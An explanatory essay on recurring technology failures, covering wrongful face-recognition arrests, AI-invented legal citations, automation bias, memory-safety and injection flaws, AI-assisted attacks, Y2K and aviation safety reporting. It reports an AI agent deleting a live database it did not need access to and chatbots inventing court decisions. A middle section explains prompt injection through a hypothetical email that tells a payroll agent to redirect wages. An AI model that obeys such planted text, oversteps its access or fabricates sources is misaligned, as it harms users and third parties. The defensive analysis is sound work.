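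In 2021 police arrested Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, for bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. An unknown member of an email list for investigators had run the suspect's picture through face recognition software. The bank's investigator told police in one county that the match came from software, but told two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in the first county. To those two counties, a guess from software of unknown quality looked like an identification by a person. Williams spent six months in jail. Police did not check whether she had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

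Counts of these arrests differ:

- An earlier ACLU count by Wessler stood at seven.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.
- Yu and Wessler listed 14 people by name in April 2026.
- The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) raised the total to 15 in June.

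The ACLU's lists depend on lawsuits and news reports, so cases can take years to appear. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 but was not on the April list. A federal judge in Kentucky allowed his lawsuit to proceed in November 2026. Arrests are also hard to count in the AI Incident Database, because it has a separate entry for Williams but also collective entries that cover many arrests.

The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since many defendants never learn that police used facial recognition. A Washington Post investigation summarized in the database found that Miami police ran about 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests. Police told fewer than 7% of defendants about the searches. Nobody has comparable figures for the whole country, so the known cases cannot be used to estimate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

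Most of the people on these lists are Black. The ACLU says tests have repeatedly found higher rates of false matches for people of colour, women, older people and young people. Better algorithms will make false matches rarer, but those that remain will still be between people who look alike.

### Invented citations in court filings

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the other side could not find the cases, the lawyers supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Newspapers around the world covered the story, and the obvious remedy was to look up each case before citing it. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the mistake, but later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

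Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the main count, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The count omits invented citations that no judge noticed. It stood at 712 at the end of 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), and at 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

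The number of recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and thinks that there are not that many cases, all things considered. But some of the decline may disappear as more cases are added. Subtracting the 1,390 cases from 2026 from the database's total leaves 944 from earlier years, and the database had only 712 of those when 2025 ended, so about a quarter were still missing. If a fifth of the cases from the third quarter of 2026 are missing too, the real figure is about 470, and there was no decline by then. The fourth quarter looks more like a real fall, though the newest cases are also the most likely to be missing.

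On the other hand, lawyers use AI more each year. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% in 2025. So even if the number of cases held steady, each use could have become safer.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used published judgments to count at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). This count is not comparable with Charlotin's figure because it also includes undisclosed uses of AI, such as a police officer asking Microsoft's Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement.

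Errors may also be getting harder to notice. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering give invented material less often, but one study found that they still did so 17% to 33% of the time (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The tools have improved since those tests.

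### When a human check helps

In most of the cases above, a person checked something that was not independent of the error. Yet after nearly every failure of this kind, somebody recommends that a person check the output.

| Case | What people relied on | Why it did not reveal the error | What could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The machine's dose display | The overdose had overwhelmed the detectors | A separate dose meter |
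| Horizon | Branch accounts | Horizon had produced them | Fujitsu's error logs |
| Robodebt | Yearly income from tax records | The total did not show when people earned it | Payslips |
| Face recognition | Lineups and photo comparisons | The search had selected a lookalike | Alibis, height, licence plate records |
| New York brief | Copies of the decisions | ChatGPT had written them too | A legal database |

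Experiments show that expertise only partly protects people from trusting wrong outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

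Training in how to use AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. All of them could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. The study had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the second group rather than errors harming the first.

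*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it. This is a problem for using human checks to keep highly capable systems safe, since people will be less accurate than the AI on more and more tasks.

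*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people relied more on a chatbot's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check an answer against a source if they open it.

Often nobody does. Checking can use up the time that AI saved, and a March 2026 study of service workers found that the main reason they skipped it was that nobody was paying attention to the errors, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). People may also check less as a system improves:

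errors that people act on = wrong outputs × share that people fail to catch

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch nine of them, so they act on one. A better version gets two wrong, but its users have stopped checking most answers and catch a fifth of the errors. They now act on an average of 1.6 wrong answers in 100, although the chatbot makes 80% fewer errors. These numbers are invented, and a chatbot that got fewer than one answer in 100 wrong would do better than the first version even if nobody checked it.

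### Human error and design faults

Norman's objection to the term "human error" applies to most of these cases. The machine in Tyler often stopped for no important reason. When it showed a message that the designers had not explained, the operator pressed a key they had provided. The Panamanian physicists should have checked the doses, but the program should also have rejected data it could not handle. Convicting them did not correct the program in other hospitals.

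The objection is weaker when someone knew about the error and carried on. In April 2026 Alabama's supreme court sanctioned a lawyer who had been told that one of his citations did not exist. He promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. It is hard to blame an interface for that. Managers at AECL and the Post Office also had more information than the people they contradicted.

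A safeguard that works even when people are careless would still be more reliable than another warning. Courts could run every filing through a program that looks up its citations. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, already offers one that checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection. As Hicks points out, the program shows whether a case exists, but somebody still has to read the case to check that it supports the argument.

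The same goes for arrests. Osorio's complaint alleges that police department policy treated face-recognition matches only as leads, but that a detective relied on one anyway, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Detroit went further after a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, and barred officers from requesting a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. Indiana has made a similar rule state law. These rules force police to find evidence that the software did not influence. They are the closest thing policing has to the interlocks on the Therac-20, although officers can evade them by not telling a judge how they found the suspect.

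### What is new with AI

Older systems also produced confident wrong answers. Horizon's false shortfalls, for example, were stated to the penny. But those systems mostly produced numbers or short messages, while a language model can also produce an argument to support its answer. The invented decisions in the New York case included judges' names, quotations and citations of their own. Readers normally take such details as a sign that somebody has done the work, but they are no longer a sign of that when AI produces the text.

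The causes of AI errors are also harder to remove. Once Hager had shown how to trigger the Therac-25's fault, AECL could find the responsible code and change it. An invented citation usually cannot be traced to a faulty line of code, because the model produces it the same way it produces correct answers. Developers can make inventions rarer through training, or add a program that looks up citations, but they cannot correct one mistake and be sure that similar ones are gone. One advantage over the older situation is that an improved model can reduce many kinds of error at once for everyone who uses it.

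Reproducing a failure is harder too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a false answer one time and a correct one the next. Companies also update their models and withdraw old ones. When a user complains, the company may try the same question, get a correct answer and conclude that nothing is wrong, much as AECL's engineers did after a day of tests in Tyler. The equivalent of Hager's experiment is to ask the question hundreds of times and count the wrong answers. That requires the exact wording, the earlier conversation and the same version of the model, which a user may no longer have by the time anyone takes the complaint seriously.

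## Security flaws that have been known for decades

Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, had to practise typing before he could trigger the Therac-25's fault at will. Attackers similarly search for an input that makes a program misbehave, and once they find one, they can use it on every computer that runs the program. A security flaw can therefore do great harm even if ordinary users would almost never run into it.

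In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the internet. It could enter a computer through finger, a service for looking up users, by sending an overlong request that overwrote part of the service's memory. It could also enter through a testing option in the email program sendmail, which ran commands sent in place of an address, or by guessing passwords. The worm relied on three kinds of flaw that are still common: memory errors, input treated as commands, and weak control over who may do what.

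*The Morris Worm* (Kelty, 2010) reports that the worm destroyed no files, but that a design mistake led it to make far more copies of itself than Morris had estimated, which slowed computers down. A court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. The US Defense Department's research agency set up a team called CERT to coordinate responses to security flaws. Administrators soon fixed the flaws the worm had used, but programmers kept writing new ones of the same kinds.

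### Memory errors

A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each piece of data. Suppose a payroll program reserves 20 characters for an employee's name and stores the hourly wage right after it. If the program never checks the length, a 25-character name spills over into the wage. When this happens by accident, the result is usually nonsense or a crash, but an attacker can choose the extra characters. If the neighbouring memory determines which instruction runs next, the attacker may be able to take over the computer.

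This is the buffer overflow, Neumann's example of a recurring flaw. A program can also read past the end of its data, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024 when it tried to read a 21st item, or keep using memory that it has already given up ("use after free"). The older programming languages C and C++ leave it to programmers to prevent these errors. *Memory-safe* languages, such as Java, Python and Rust, have built-in checks that reject the faulty program or stop it before it can overwrite anything. A program stopped this way has still failed, as Cloudflare's Rust software did when it crashed in November 2025, but a crash is much better than letting an attacker take control.

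For more than two decades, memory errors made up about two-thirds of the critical security flaws in Windows, Linux, Android, iOS and other major systems, according to the February 2025 "Inside Risks" column *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*. Companies spent heavily on code review and error-finding tools, yet the rate of memory flaws stayed roughly constant. They also added partial defences, such as shuffling where a program keeps its data so that attackers have to guess, but attackers learned to get around them.

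Android had already broken this pattern when the column appeared. Memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to the security company ThreatDown, and Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time. The counts are better evidence, since a share can fall just because other flaws become more common. The number of memory errors fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

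Google concentrated on new Android code rather than rewriting the old, and in the first three quarters of 2025 its programmers added slightly more Rust than C++. But Rust cannot explain the whole decline. Between 2020 and 2022 its programmers were still adding far more C++ than Rust, yet the count had already fallen by more than half. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, probably account for part of the early fall, and better tools for finding errors may account for some too.

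The comparison between languages is more direct. Google had found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ in Android is about 1,000 per million. People have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, and a rate based on a single flaw is imprecise. But even if the Rust code contained ten such flaws, its density would be 2 per million lines, still about 500 times lower.

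The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which operating systems need for tasks such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. Google caught the flaw before release. Android also leaves strips of inaccessible memory next to some data, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently overwriting something. The crash report did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers, and Google has since changed the reports.

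### Why the remedy spread slowly

Memory-safe languages existed long before Rust. The column attributes their slow adoption to a market failure much like the one Schneier blamed for outages, in which companies pay for prevention but others bear most of the losses. Customers might pay more for safer software, but they cannot easily tell which software is safer, and they have no common vocabulary for requesting it.

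The co-authors therefore called for standards that define levels of memory safety without prescribing a technology. A government could then require, for example, that all network equipment shipped after 2034 have strong memory safety. Suppliers could comply by using Rust, processors that block memory errors, or another method.

Google's experience weakens the cost argument somewhat. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison used changes of similar size from overlapping groups of programmers, although teams may have picked Rust for tasks that suited it. If the savings are real, companies have a selfish reason to switch. But Google had the resources to prepare for years first, and a small door-lock manufacturer might reasonably doubt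 that it would benefit as much.

New languages also don't fix old code. According to the column, there were several billion lines of C and C++, and replacing all of them was probably impossible. Programs written in safe languages often depend on this code too, because the software that runs Python or Java is often written in C or C++.

### Proofs for old code

A *formal proof* can make old code safer without replacing it. It shows that a program will work on every input of a certain kind, not just the inputs somebody tested, and a separate program checks each step of the argument. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components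 that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of the project's test programs would finish without a crash or memory error, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, which most phones and laptops don't have. They also don't cover programs that use the libraries in ways the tests don't.

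A more general limit is that a proof covers only the properties someone specified, in a model that may leave something out. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this expertise, but their point is sound. The limit matters less for memory errors than for most faults, because "never writes outside its own memory" is fairly easy to state precisely. But the payroll program that counts hours after midnight as zero could meet that requirement and still underpay everyone on the night shift.

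### Input treated as commands

Many programs keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. When a clerk at the payroll company searches for O'Brien, the program puts the name between single quotation marks in a command that means "find the employee called 'O'Brien'". The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the remaining letters as part of the command, so it returns an error. An attacker who sees that error knows that text from the search box can become part of a command. In an attack called *SQL injection*, they enter text that forms a valid command, which may let them read or change the whole payroll.

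The standard remedy is to send the command and the data separately. The program first sends the database a complete command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database works out what the command means. The program then sends the name, and the database puts it in the blank without looking for commands in it. The name O'Brien no longer breaks the command, and anything an attacker types is treated only as a name. Database systems have offered this for more than twenty years, so nearly every new SQL injection is a recurrence.

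SQL injection remains common because programmers have to use the safe method every time, and one forgotten search box can be enough to let an attacker in. Such flaws have also become easier to find. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) relays a CrowdStrike analyst's account of someone who told an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina. Despite rudimentary instructions, the agent found and exploited an SQL injection flaw within 90 minutes.

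Now suppose the payroll company has an AI agent read employees' emails and update their records. One email contains a sentence telling the agent to send a colleague's wages to a different bank account. If the agent obeys, it has treated text it was supposed to process as a command. Simon Willison named this *prompt injection* in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database makes the same mistake.

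The SQL remedy does not work for language models, because they have no equivalent of the blank. A database can determine what a command means before it receives any data, but a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one stretch of text, and every part of it can affect what the model does next. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, and train the model to ignore instructions between the marks. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions but does not guarantee that it won't, because the marks are also text that the model has to interpret.

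Even with better marks, the agent would still have to decide which instructions in an email to follow. An employee who writes "I've moved, please update my address" is giving an instruction that the company wants the agent to act on. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what they are allowed to ask for, and an attacker can lie about both.

Developers can still limit the damage. The payroll company could have ordinary software confirm every change of bank account with the employee by phone, whatever the agent has decided. It could also split the system so that the part that reads outside email cannot change records. The second measure makes the agent somewhat less useful, since it can no longer handle a simple request by itself.

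An AI agent obeying a malicious email is therefore not in itself a recurrence, whereas most SQL injections are. But if the agent could also change employees' bank details without confirmation, the resulting theft of wages is a recurrence, because companies knew how to prevent it long before language models existed.

### Weak control over who may do what

In *access control*, a system establishes who somebody is, usually with a password, and then decides what that person may do.

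Some manufacturers give every camera of a certain model the same default password and print it in the manual. Many buyers never change it, so anyone with the manual can log in to their cameras. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, home routers and other devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. Manufacturers can prevent this by giving each device its own password or making the buyer choose one. British law has required this for consumer devices since April 2024, and manufacturers that don't comply can be fined.

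Excessive permissions defeat the second part. The clerk who answers questions about pay needs to look up one employee at a time, but may have an account that can change every salary in the company, perhaps because it was quicker to set up. Anyone who steals the clerk's password can then change those salaries. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the *principle of least privilege*, that every program and user should have only the access their task requires. Saltzer later served on the panel that reviewed Neumann's "Inside Risks" columns.

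The principle of least privilege is easy to accept but tedious to apply, because somebody has to work out what access each task requires and revise it whenever jobs change. People who have too little access complain the same day, but nobody complains about having too much until there is an attack.

AI agents make this harder. In May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised organizations to be cautious about adopting AI agents (Doyle, 2026, *NCSC warns organisations not to rush into agentic AI*). The agencies warned that agents can have too much access to systems, data and tools, and can act too fast for people to review what they do (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*).

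An employee's duties are mostly known in advance, but people buy a general-purpose agent to handle tasks they have not thought of yet, so they have a reason to give it access to everything. Asking the owner to approve each step helps only as long as the owner reads the requests. Replit's agent could delete Jason Lemkin's live database because it had access its development work did not require. Through prompt injection, a stranger who can get text in front of an agent may also be able to use its permissions, including those it does not need.

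### What the CWE Top 25 measures

MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains a catalogue of more than 900 kinds of flaw called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and ranks the 25 most dangerous. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) is the current list. It is based on 39,080 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from June 2024 to June 2025, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula:

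score = frequency × average severity × 100

MITRE first rescales the number of vulnerabilities and their average severity, so that the lowest value of each among all the weaknesses becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In a hypothetical example, the rarest weakness has no vulnerabilities and the most common has 5,000, while average severity ranges from 2 to 10. A weakness with 3,000 vulnerabilities and an average severity of 6 scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. One with 1,000 vulnerabilities and an average severity of 10 scores 0.2 × 1 × 100 = 20. The first ranks higher, although its vulnerabilities are much less severe on average.

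The list also shows how many vulnerabilities of each kind are in KEV, a US government catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. That number is not part of the score, and it produces quite a different order:

| Weakness | Class | Rank | Known to have been exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text runs as a program in other people's browsers) | Input treated as commands | 1 | 7 |
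| SQL injection | Input treated as commands | 2 | 4 |
| Missing authorization (the system does not check what a user may do) | Access control | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write | Memory error | 5 | 12 |
| Use after free | Memory error | 7 | 14 |
| Operating system command injection | Input treated as commands | 9 | 20 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | Access control | 21 | 11 |

Sixteen of the 25 weaknesses clearly belong to the three classes: six memory errors, five kinds of injection and five failures of access control. These 16 account for 95 of the 123 known exploitations on the list, though a vulnerability with two labels may count twice. All three classes have persisted since 1988.

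The list is much less useful for showing trends. Three kinds of buffer overflow were new to it in 2025, at ranks 11, 14 and 16, because MITRE stopped counting many specific weaknesses under broader ones that year. This change probably also explains part of the fall of out-of-bounds write from second place to fifth, since some overflows used to count towards it.

Improper privilege management, a form of excessive permission, fell from 15th to 29th, according to MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* (2025), which lists the weaknesses that ranked just below the top 25. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives it 219 vulnerabilities under the new method and 633 under the old one. The higher count would probably have kept it in the top 25. According to the same analysis, SQL injection gained almost 1,000 records in a year, but most weaknesses gained some because the total number of records grew.

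MITRE has a better way of correcting labels than Neumann had for his index. It picked out 9,468 records whose labels looked vague or doubtful and asked the organizations that had published them to check the labels, using suggestions from a language model. It got answers on about a quarter of the records. Like Neumann's index, the list has no measure of exposure, so the extra SQL injection records could come from more programming or more people looking for flaws, rather than worse programming.

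### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that people carried out with AI agents. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers combining cheap open models with software originally written for authorized security tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents' advantages were speed, low cost and thoroughness. They could find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

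An attacker can make old weaknesses much more dangerous just by checking more computers. Suppose an organization has set up 99% of its 1,000 computers correctly, leaving ten with a known flaw. A human attacker with time to examine 50 computers has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An AI agent that examines all 1,000 will probably find several. The organization would probably have escaped a break-in by the human, but it is almost certain to suffer one from the agent, even though its standards have not changed.

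The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar argument three weeks earlier, blaming vulnerabilities that organizations had "tolerated for far too long". AI was also helping defenders. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported Horne's statement that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But a fix protects only the computers whose owners install it, and David Chismon, who co-wrote the November post, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

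The finding that almost nothing was new covers only the attacks that the NCSC knew about. The agency described the agents' activity as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future tools might be stealthier. A quiet attack through an unknown flaw would be less likely to reach the agency's records, so the true share of novel attacks could be higher.

It is also easier to say after an attack that good practice would have prevented it than to maintain good practice on every computer beforehand. Still, the finding helps somebody decide what to do first, since it favours installing updates and removing unnecessary access over buying protection against exotic AI attacks. The finding may soon be out of date, because some of the attackers were using older models. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, warned that progress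 in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

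## Failures that were fixed or became rare, and what fixed them

Memory errors in Android became rarer after Google changed the programming languages it used. Few other failures in RISKS have a similar success story. Neumann always welcomed reports of successes, but he wrote in the introduction to his index that "there appear to be very few real successes".

Four of the better candidates for a fixed class of failure are the year 2000 date fault, airliner crashes, American voting machines that kept no paper record, and unencrypted web traffic. All four improved, but it is less clear that each counts as fixed, which requires that a known remedy lowered the failure rate and kept it low.

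### The year 2000 fault

In the 1950s and 1960s memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected the resulting date problem to disappear as owners replaced their computers and programs, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. But many owners kept the old programs, and programmers continued to use two-digit years in new ones.

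A program that calculates ages by subtracting two-digit years would give the age of someone born in 1960 as 39 in 1999 (99 − 60) and −60 in 2000 (0 − 60). Some programs failed before 2000. In 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited Mary Bandar, who was born in 1888, to join its kindergarten, because 92 − 88 is 4.

The thorough repair was to store all four digits, which meant changing every file that held a date and every program that read one. A cheaper repair, *windowing*, kept two digits and chose a pivot year. With a pivot of 30, which works until 2030, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Many organizations outside the United States instead set their computers' clocks back, according to the committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

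Nobody could order everyone to make the Year 2000 repairs. Regulators could put pressure on banks and brokers, but small chemical producers, for example, had no comparable supervisor. Congress passed one law to protect companies that shared information about their readiness in good faith, and another to discourage frivolous lawsuits. Industries also checked on one another. Banks assessed the telephone companies, which assessed the power companies. The Commerce Department estimated the cost of the work in the United States at about $100 billion, while the consultancy Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. Part of that paid for new systems that organizations would have bought later anyway.

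The committee knew of hundreds of failures after 1 January 2000, including late Medicare payments, double charges on credit cards and trouble with a spy satellite system, but it found no serious disruption. Some failures were still serious for the people involved. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, an unrepaired program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong results from a prenatal screening test. Four of these women had pregnancies affected by Down's syndrome that the test should have flagged.

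Sceptics concluded that the Y2K danger had been exaggerated. Their best evidence is that Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person than the United States and also had little disruption. The committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that these countries depended less on computers, started late enough to use American tools and experience, and had staff ready to work by hand. Some failures abroad were also left out of official reports: 32 countries listed no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, thought people were too embarrassed to mention them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

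These explanations are plausible, but the people who offered them had a stake in the answer. The committee had spent two years urging organizations to prepare. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) called the worldwide effort "a uniquely successful experience in international cooperation" in a report that the national coordinators were invited to review before publication.

The sceptics were right about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, or ten chips in a million rather than at least 20,000. The danger to ordinary business software is harder to dismiss, because programmers could set a test computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. These tests showed that the fault was real and that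 a repair worked on a given program, but not how much disruption there would have been if no one had acted, or whether $50 billion would have been enough.

### Leap years, GPS weeks and 2038

Programmers kept making the kind of mistake that causes a fault to strike nearly every system on the same day. This is a better test of whether the problem was fixed than the failure rate, because such a fault has no earlier rate to compare with.

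| Date fault | Mechanism | A later failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leap years | A program mishandles 29 February, for instance by adding one to the year and getting a date that does not exist | Microsoft's Azure cloud service failed on 29 February 2012, and card payments at fuel pumps across New Zealand failed on 29 February 2024 |
| GPS week rollover | The original satellite signal numbers weeks from 0 to 1,023, then starts again at 0 | New York City's wireless network for police and traffic equipment went down for days in April 2019 |
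| The 2038 limit | A 32-bit counter of seconds since the start of 1970 runs out on 19 January 2038 | Some web servers crashed in May 2006 because their settings gave database requests a billion seconds to finish, which went past the limit |

New York's failure was a recurrence. The week counter had already rolled over in August 1999, the date of the next rollover was predictable, and most owners of GPS equipment updated their equipment in time. Windowing also caused trouble for its users, as the committee had predicted. Splunk's software, which many businesses use to search computer logs, recognized two-digit years only up to 19, so customers had to install a correction before 1 January 2020.

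In 2000 the committee did not expect pervasive problems in 2038, partly because people would remember the fuss about 2000. That reason is weak, because New York's staff had the same memories and an exact date. A better reason for optimism is that most new computers use a 64-bit counter, which will not run out for billions of years. The risk is mainly in older industrial equipment that nobody has a reason to open before 2038. People fixed the year-2000 fault very well, but programs that cannot handle some of the dates they will have to process are still in use.

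### Commercial aviation

Aviation, unlike the other cases, has a public count of both failures and exposure. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. The rate fell by more than a third, on top of the much larger fall since 1970 that McGregor cited. The later period had only about 31 fatal accidents, so chance could account for some of the recent fall.

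The overall accident rate barely declined. IATA gives an average of 1.31 accidents per million flights for the last ten years and 1.27 for the last five, which implies about 1.35 for the five before that. Part of the reason is that IATA counts an event as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million, and it has not raised that threshold for inflation since 2005, so some events now count that would once have fallen below it.

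Engines, navigation, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, so no single remedy explains aviation's safety record. Independent investigation usually gets some of the credit. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates each airline crash and publishes what it finds. It has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticize the department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules. The board can only recommend changes, but the department has to reply. Norman noted that the law also keeps the board's reports out of court cases about who was to blame, so investigators have less reason to fear that lawyers will misuse the results.

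If investigations were the main cause of safety, regions that complete more of them should have fewer accidents. IATA's figures allow a rough check:

| Region of the airline or investigation | Required accident reports completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
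| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Africa fits the theory that investigations prevent accidents, but the rest of the table does not. The region with the best completion rate has the second-worst accident rate. Even in Africa, poverty could cause both the missing reports and the crashes. The regional figures therefore provide little support for the theory, but they are also weak evidence against it, since airlines everywhere can read reports from any region.

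The history of single accidents is better evidence. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing everyone on board. The NTSB found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). After the crash, the FAA made airlines install an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets too close to the ground, and crashes of this kind became much rarer. The FAA also asked NASA to set up a system for sharing reports of near misses.

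### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA cannot punish pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
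2. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to analyse in full. An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. They remove everything that could identify the reporter, and return the strip of the form with the person's name on it as proof of submission.
4. They label the report using a fixed taxonomy, check the labels and add it to a public database.
5. They destroy the original.

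A pilot who reports a mistake also gets some protection. Even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided the pilot sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Norman thought it was critical that the reporter's supervisors not see the report. He said reporting systems in other industries, such as the nuclear industry, had failed because reports passed through managers, who had reasons to sanitize them or to think badly of their authors.

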